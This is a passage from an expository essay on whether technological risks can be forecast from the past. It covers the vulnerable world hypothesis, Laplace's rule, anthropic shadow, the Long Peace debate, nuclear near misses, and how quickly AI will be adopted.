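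It is uncertain whether the world as a whole is becoming more tightly coupled, because no long-run measure of coupling appears to exist. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. This case shows the damage coupling can do, but it doesn't establish a trend. Trade rose from about a quarter of world output in 1970 to around 60 percent in 2008 and has not grown much since, but it measures how connected countries are rather than how quickly a failure in one place spreads to another.

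### Novelty, and effects that rebound

The evidence that innovations are becoming more novel is weaker still. In a 2023 study, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 3.9 million American patents and found that newer ones were less likely to displace the work that came before them, which suggests they are less novel. Other researchers think flaws in the data explain part of that decline.

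A better argument for rising novelty is that the number of untested combinations grows much faster than the number of chemicals in use. With 1,000 chemicals there are 499,500 possible pairs, and with 10,000 there are about 50 million, too many to test them all. But most pairs never mix in quantities that matter, so the danger is smaller than these numbers suggest.

People's reactions add more uncertainty. In *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), the historian Edward Tenner described "revenge effects", in which a technology works as designed but people or nature respond in a way that undoes the gain or creates a new problem. Air conditioners cool underground trains but release heat that makes the platforms hotter. Better helmets and padding encouraged American football players to tackle harder. Tenner thought modern technology had often replaced sudden disasters with slow, chronic problems that need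 constant attention. He still considered many of these trade-offs worthwhile, so his examples don't show that the harms outweigh the benefits.

Forecasters can account for how people react to a technology once researchers have studied those reactions. Parson reports that drivers who get more fuel-efficient cars drive more, which cancels up to a third of the fuel saving. If a new engine would otherwise cut fuel use by 30 percent, planners can therefore expect a cut of at least 20 percent. Reactions to general-purpose technologies are harder to predict because so much depends on how people choose to use them. Parson gives smartphones and gene editing as examples, and expects artificial intelligence to create more risks of this kind.

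The evidence supports the claims about greater scale and faster spread, but those about coupling and novelty remain largely unproven. Little of the evidence measures predictability directly. Experts have scored old lists of predicted inventions, but no comparable record shows how well people in each decade foresaw side effects.

### Learning from mistakes

Even if surprises are becoming more common, people may be getting better at finding and correcting them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mostly by trial and error. He distinguished anticipation, which tries to prevent harm before it happens, from resilience, the ability to recover afterwards. Anticipation works well against known dangers, but preparing for unknown ones means guessing, and resources used on hazards that never appear are not available for those that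 do. A ban can also cause deaths by blocking a product that would have replaced something worse, as CFCs replaced poisonous refrigerants.

Wildavsky's argument depends on errors being small, visible and reversible. The use of CFCs came close to failing all three conditions, because its effects were global, took decades to detect and will take decades more to undo. Anticipation helped prevent worse damage, since Molina and Rowland predicted the harm from theory before anyone had observed it.

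The policy analyst Adam Thierer, writing on Technology Liberation Front, makes a related case about social effects. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis warned in the *Harvard Law Review* that instantaneous photographs had invaded private life. People soon developed manners and some legal remedies for dealing with cameras. Thierer calls this muddling through and thinks living with a technology teaches lessons nobody could have learned in advance. The critic Michael Sacasas replied that getting used to a change does not prove it was harmless. Thierer accepted the point and added that people may never agree on how to judge what they lost. Adaptation is therefore good evidence that societies can cope, but it is not by itself evidence of net benefit.

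Monitoring speeds up trial and error. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years. Detection had taken about six years, compared with more than forty for the original problem. But monitoring depends on continued funding. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. In November 2026 governments discussed new measuring stations, mainly in poorer regions, but could not agree on how to run them, according to the Ozone Secretariat. At the same meeting they were still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports imply.

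### How many alarms were false?

If most warnings about technology are wrong, people can reasonably discount the next one. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, covers warnings that turned out to be right, including those about CFCs, leaded petrol and asbestos. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999.

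Critics objected that a collection of ignored warnings can't show how often warnings are wrong. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence showed the action was unnecessary. Four cases met this definition: the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, fears about the safety of irradiated food, and the response to a maize disease.

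Hansen and Tickner excluded the other 84 for several reasons. Some risks had turned out to be real. Others were still in dispute, had never led to regulation, or looked harmless only to writers who defined the risk too narrowly. In other cases, the action had reduced one risk while increasing another.

Four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false, because the 88 cases were not a random sample of warnings. An alarm that frightened the public for years but led to no regulation could not count as false. Neither could an unresolved case, which favours precaution because it is very difficult to prove that something is harmless. The review does show that many regulations often cited as needless are not what their critics claim.

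One chapter of the second volume may describe a false alarm. It presented brain tumours from mobile phones as an early warning that deserved action, but a 2024 review of 63 studies, commissioned by the World Health Organization, found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

Wildavsky used different standards and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *But Is It True?* (1995), he and his students examined well-known environmental and health scares and judged most of them to be false, unproven or trivial. He included global warming among the doubtful ones, and the warming since then is strong evidence against that judgment. As with the futurists' predictions, the result depends on who picks the cases and what counts as a miss, so neither count gives a base rate that a forecaster could apply to the next warning.

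### When there is no precedent

The Quillette essayist, citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus, objects more generally that people have less reason to prefer a practice when there is less precedent for it working. For nearly all of settled history, each generation lived much like the one before, so continuous rapid change is itself a practice with few precedents.

However, a lack of precedents leaves less evidence for pessimism as well as for optimism. With no trials to go on, Laplace's formula gives a 50 percent chance of success, which reflects ignorance rather than danger. Novelty is also a matter of degree. Suppose familiar innovations bring a net benefit 90 percent of the time, and a forecaster gives a completely unfamiliar one a 50 percent chance. If a new technology is equally likely to behave like either kind, its chance is 70 percent. The record still raises the estimate above 50 percent,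 but not to the 90 percent an optimist might quote. The objection leaves out the size of the possible loss, which could justify caution even at 90 percent if it were large enough.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that artificial intelligence will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Electricity spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a big electric motor. The large gains did not come until the 1920s, after owners had given each machine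 its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

This argument partly avoids the novelty objection because it doesn't depend on AI resembling the dynamo. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the firms, professions and regulators that adopt AI still change at human speed, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a survey in which about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If they are right, societies will have time to notice harm and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, much as Wildavsky did.

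The strongest criticism came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change. Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in 2025 that professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. They also argued that AI could speed up its own development inside a few laboratories. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would then do little to slow the technology.

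Evidence from 2026 counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They expected AI to far surpass people, as it had in chess, at only a few real-world mental tasks. Since then, AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that experts had failed to prove for decades, and their progress in software has sped up by METR's measure. AI also seems to be spreading faster than electricity did, at least in research. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, American and British scientists said AI was saving them hours of work every week, and OpenAI's researchers were using AI agents on a large scale.

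The central claim about bottlenecks has held up better. More of those scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk, as one would expect if ideas come faster but laboratory work does not speed up. OpenAI also has fewer barriers to adopting AI than almost any other organisation, so its experience shows how fast adoption can be but is a poor guide to the usual pace. But if AI research can accelerate inside a few companies, those companies matter more than the average employer, and the slow spread of electricity through factories is the wrong precedent for them.

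In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until somebody builds a system that can do essentially everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree about how likely that is. The history of electricity is useful for predicting how offices and hospitals will adopt tools that still need people to work around their weaknesses, but not for predicting when, or whether, those weaknesses will disappear.

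## What does survival so far say about rare catastrophes?

If one in a thousand new technologies brought a society a loss of 10,000 units and each of the others brought a gain of 1, the average result would be a loss of about 9 units per technology. But after 300 technologies, there would still be a 74 percent chance that every one so far had brought a gain.

Those 300 results are very consistent, but they don't establish the true average, which depends mostly on an event missing from the data. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a certain event, a forecaster can be 95 percent confident only that its chance is below about 3/*n* per trial. After 300 trials, that limit is about 1 percent, ten times the true chance. For the investor with 100 projects, the rare event was instead a large gain, and no project could lose more than $1 million.

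### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. They can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

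Bostrom's main illustration is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but he had no way of knowing then how hard a bomb would be to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough.

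Szilard could have tried to keep the secret, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea, and to persuade them not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. A government ban on nuclear physics would have made people wonder about the reason. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and kept everyone under close watch after a few cities were destroyed. Very few people would have to want such destruction for it to happen. If one person in 100 million did, there would be about 80 of them today.

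Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a general form of this worry. It holds that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. The world also can't reliably solve global coordination problems, especially when countries think their security is at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely, so that many act out of self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

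Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop of more than 50 percent in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom set this threshold lower than a disaster from which a society cannot recover because people might accept drastic precautions to prevent something much less bad than extinction.

A black ball could be a weapon that anyone can make, but it could also be a technology that lets a country destroy its rival without fear of retaliation, so that each side feels pressure to attack first. It could be something that millions of people use for ordinary reasons, as fossil fuels would have been if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Or it could be an experiment with a danger that nobody noticed.

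Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also thinks that much stronger policing and global governance could prevent disaster even after a black ball is drawn. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that governments have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, so a world state that watched everyone could itself become a catastrophe.

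### What a thousand harmless draws establish

Laplace's rule extends to any number of future inventions. If *p* is the unknown chance that an invention is harmless, the chance of *n* harmless inventions in a row is the average of *p*^*n* over all values of *p* from 0 to 1, each counted equally, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + *m* in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* inventions are harmless after *n* harmless ones:

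(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 harmless inventions, the risk of catastrophe from the next one is 1 in 1,002, but the risk over the next 1,000 is about one half. A civilisation can therefore have good reason to feel safe about the next invention but not about continuing to invent.

These figures depend heavily on the prior, meaning what the forecaster believed before seeing any inventions. The table compares four priors, each combined with the same record of 1,000 harmless draws.

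| Prior belief about black balls | Risk from the next draw | Risk over the next 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Every proportion is equally likely | 1 in 1,002 | 50% |
| Very low and very high proportions are more likely (the Jeffreys prior) | 1 in 2,002 | 29% |
| 50% chance of none, otherwise every proportion is equally likely | about 1 in a million | 0.05% |
| 50% chance of none, otherwise 1 ball in 10,000 is black | 1 in 21,000 | 4.5% |

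The third forecaster ends up almost certain that the urn contains no black balls, because under most of the alternatives, one would have been drawn long ago. The fourth has learned very little, because if one ball in 10,000 is black, 1,000 draws would still include no black ball about 90 percent of the time. This forecaster's belief that black balls exist falls only from 50 percent to 47.5. The record is therefore much stronger evidence against common black balls than against rare ones.

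The forecaster must also decide what counts as a draw. With the uniform prior, the risk is roughly *m*/(*n* + *m*), so it depends on how much inventing lies ahead relative to how much people have already done. Counting each year since the start of farming as one draw gives about 10,000 past draws and a risk of 1 percent for the next century. Counting only the last 250 years gives 28 percent. If the next century brings ten times as many inventions as all of history, the risk is 91 percent. None of these is a real estimate of danger, since all three come from the same safe history.

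### Does the urn stay the same?

Inventions depend on earlier ones, but Laplace's formula treats them as independent draws from an urn that never changes. A village blacksmith in 1500 could not have built anything that threatened the whole world, so counting early inventions as safe draws makes the record look more reassuring than it is.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that dangerous weapons usually come from people who understand nature well enough to know where to look, rather than from random search. He is answering the argument that any simple, disastrous arrangement of matter would already have arisen by chance. But water molecules alone can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements have occurred by chance in billions of years.

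Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium dust, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. Ordinary fires go out in carbon dioxide, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so someone who learned enough chemistry to produce oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't worked out the chemistry in detail, but his example shows how a long safe history could depend on ignorance. The American admiral William Leahy, who had a background in explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

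The urn can also become safer. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that most dangerous inventions have antidotes. Cheap and effective vaccines, for example, would make an engineered virus less dangerous. If an urn contains only a black ball and its antidote, someone drawing one ball at a time has a 50 percent chance of getting the black one first, while someone who draws both at once is safe. The essay concludes that having more inventors and faster invention can reduce the total risk.

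Speed helps if the danger builds up over time. With a 2 percent chance of disaster each year, waiting 20 years for an antidote means a total risk of 33 percent, and waiting 10 years means 18 percent. The essay accepts that speed doesn't help if the first use of the black ball is fatal. The argument also assumes that antidotes exist, and that society will be safe once it has discovered everything. Both assumptions may be right for disease, but eighty years of research have produced no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

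Societies adapt in other ways too. Nielsen notes that fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, flame-resistant materials and building laws, so a technology's danger depends partly on its surroundings. Bostrom allows for this when he says that vulnerabilities can open and close. But adaptation can be slow even when everyone knows about the danger. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe observe that governments have disarmed only to a limited extent after more than half a century under the threat of nuclear war. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and still has roughly 12,000.

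Another objection is that the hypothesis fits any history. A thousand years without disaster would not refute it, because the next ball could always be black. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says statistics cannot settle the question until somebody draws a black ball or empties the urn. Nielsen agrees that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, and adds that even a catastrophe would not prove that one had been nearly inevitable. The opposite view, that no such technology remains to be discovered, is not testable in the usual sense either. People can still judge both views by what they know about physics, biology and government, and can test narrower claims, such as whether a particular virus would spread.

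### Would survivors underestimate the danger?

Nobody could look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this effect leads people to underestimate the risk of events that could end humanity, such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions.

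In their example, an enormous eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in any million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those and on all 500 of the others. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was one in two. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the survivors' estimate is too low by a factor of 5.5. They think people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history if the event would certainly kill everyone.

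*Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this to human predictions of doom. People can see that a prophecy of doom was wrong only if the world survives, so past failures would be little evidence about the next prophecy.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 compares what survivors see with the chance of an eruption, which the example fixes at one half. Real forecasters don't know that chance and have to infer it from what they see. The next table shows how they should do this by adding 1,000 quieter planets, where the chance of an eruption is 10 percent.

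| | Quiet planets | Violent planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 900 | 500 |
| Eruption, people survive | 10 | 50 |
| Eruption, everyone dies | 90 | 450 |

If a geologist on one of these planets finds no sign of an eruption, the planet could be any of 900 quiet ones or 500 violent ones, so the odds are 9 to 5 that it is quiet. An astronomer watching from a safe distance, who could see an eruption even if it killed everyone there, would get the same odds after seeing none. If the geologist finds an eruption, the odds that the planet is quiet are 10 to 50, or 1 to 5. The astronomer's odds after any eruption, fatal or not, are 100 to 500, which is also 1 to 5. Fatal eruptions remove nine-tenths of the erupting planets of each kind, so they don't change the proportions among those that remain.

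Two effects cancel out here. The geologist's survival is evidence for a quiet planet, because people survive on 910 of the quiet planets and only 550 of the violent ones. Given that survival, the lack of an eruption adds less evidence than it otherwise would, since most surviving planets of both kinds have not had one. Together, the two pieces of evidence give odds of 9 to 5 in favor of a quiet planet. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues accounted for the second effect but neglected the first.

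Thomas makes the same point with a man who tosses a coin to find out whether it is biased. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but it stays silent during these tosses. If the man doesn't know how many heads there were, the silence suggests that there were few. But once he has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. In the same way, once a geologist has counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal does not mean the count is misleading.

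Survival would be weaker evidence of safety if somebody had picked the survivors because they survived. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from their long lives, but she would learn a great deal if she picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100. Ćirković and colleagues treat humanity like the centenarians, but Thomas shows that a forecaster who knows the set-up should not simply assume that humanity resembles them.

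Philosophers may still dispute one step, because catastrophes change how many people ever live, and some theories treat a person's own existence as evidence about that number. Thomas thinks people should base their expectations on known chances in the ordinary way rather than let such theories override them, but admits that this will be controversial.

If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is evidence about natural dangers. Our species is about 200,000 years old. If we had faced a 1 in 14,000 chance of extinction each year, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million.

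People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. If the risk of a civilisation-ending nuclear war had been 10 percent a year, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 5,000, so survival is good evidence that the risk was lower than that. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 44 percent, so survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. Survival provides almost no evidence about the risk from a technology invented last year.

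### Do decades of peace show a trend?

The great powers have not fought a major war against one another for several decades. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker discussed this "Long Peace" as one of several declines in violence. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study the statistics of extreme events, think the quiet period is too short to show that the danger of war has fallen.

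Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. By their count, wars with more than 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied greatly. They argue that sixty years without such a war is far too short a period to establish a decline.

If these wars start at random and the danger never changes, the chance of a gap of at least 60 years is e^(−60/93), or about 52 percent. If the danger had halved, so that the average gap was 186 years, the chance would be 72 percent, only about 1.4 times as high. With the danger unchanged, the gap would have to last about 280 years before its chance fell to one in twenty.

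The average death toll of past wars is also misleading because, by Cirillo and Taleb's estimates, most of the expected deaths come from wars larger than nearly all those on record. They estimate that a very large war is less than five times as rare as one that kills a tenth as many people. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds more to the expected number of deaths than the step below it, up to the limit set by the world's population. After allowing for this, they put the average death toll of large conflicts, adjusted for population growth, at about two to three times the recorded average, depending on which conflicts they included.

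As a warning, Cirillo and Taleb's *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* also quotes the historian H. T. Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining and that his country had recently enjoyed nearly forty years of peace. The next hundred years included both world wars.

*Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker's reply to an earlier article by Taleb, says that the Long Peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast. It adds that the case for a real change doesn't depend only on how long the peace has lasted. Developed countries had also shortened military service, cut the share of their income spent on armed forces and stopped planning wars against one another. Hardly anyone would say that France and Germany are as likely to fight now as they were in 1910.

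This is a good reply, because evidence about causes can reveal a change even when wars are too rare for a count of them to show it. But a forecast based on causes has to change when the causes do. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and several European countries have since expanded conscription and raised military spending. Some of Pinker's indicators have therefore moved the other way, even though the great powers have still not fought one another directly.

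Cirillo and Taleb sometimes claim more than their numbers support. In their 2015 paper, they correctly say that the data favour neither a change in violence nor the lack of one. In a later paper, they call the idea of a decline statistically invalid, but a test that could easily miss a halving of the danger can't show that the danger has stayed the same.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a safer world. Pinker says that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. Cirillo and Taleb think it is incoherent to claim that violence has fallen when the risk of extreme events may not have fallen. Suppose the yearly chance of a great war fell from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, but its death toll rose from 50 million to 1 billion. War would be less likely, but expected deaths would rise from 1 million to 5 million a year. Pinker's claim is coherent,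 but expected deaths matter more than the chance of war if the goal is to avoid catastrophe.

### What near misses add

No nuclear war has occurred since 1945, but this could be because the world was very safe or because it was very lucky. Near misses can help show which. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Bostrom writes that since the Cold War ended, historians have found a disturbing number of such incidents, though they disagree about how close the world came to war.

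Near misses let a forecaster split the risk into two parts, how often alarms occur and how likely each one is to lead to war. Suppose there have been ten serious alarms in 81 years. If each had carried a 50 percent chance of war, the chance of surviving all ten would have been about 1 in 1,000, so the safeguards must have been better than that. If each had carried a 10 percent chance, the chance of surviving would have been 35 percent, and the average risk would have been about 1.2 percent a year. At 1 percent per alarm, the average risk would have been about 0.12 percent a year. Survival alone can't reliably distinguish the last two cases, but engineers and historians can examine what stopped each alarm. If a second radar showed an empty sky, that safeguard will probably work again. One officer's judgement is less dependable, because a different person might have been on duty.

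Near misses are hard to count and interpret. Governments keep many of them secret, so a period may have a long list because its archives are open rather than because it was dangerous. A false alarm that a routine check catches in a minute is partly evidence that the system works. Armed forces also change their procedures after a scare, so old incidents may overstate the present risk, although new weapons can fail in new ways.

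Mistakes in scientific predictions are another kind of warning. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would release as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT, with a range of 4 to 8 million. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

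The real risk can be much higher than the calculated one, because the calculation may be wrong. Suppose scientists put the chance that an experiment destroys the world at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and in those cases the true chance is 1 percent. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the scientists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Independent checks of the calculation can reduce that part of the risk before anyone runs the experiment. For an entirely new technology, these checks may be the only evidence available, because nobody has had a chance to record a near miss.
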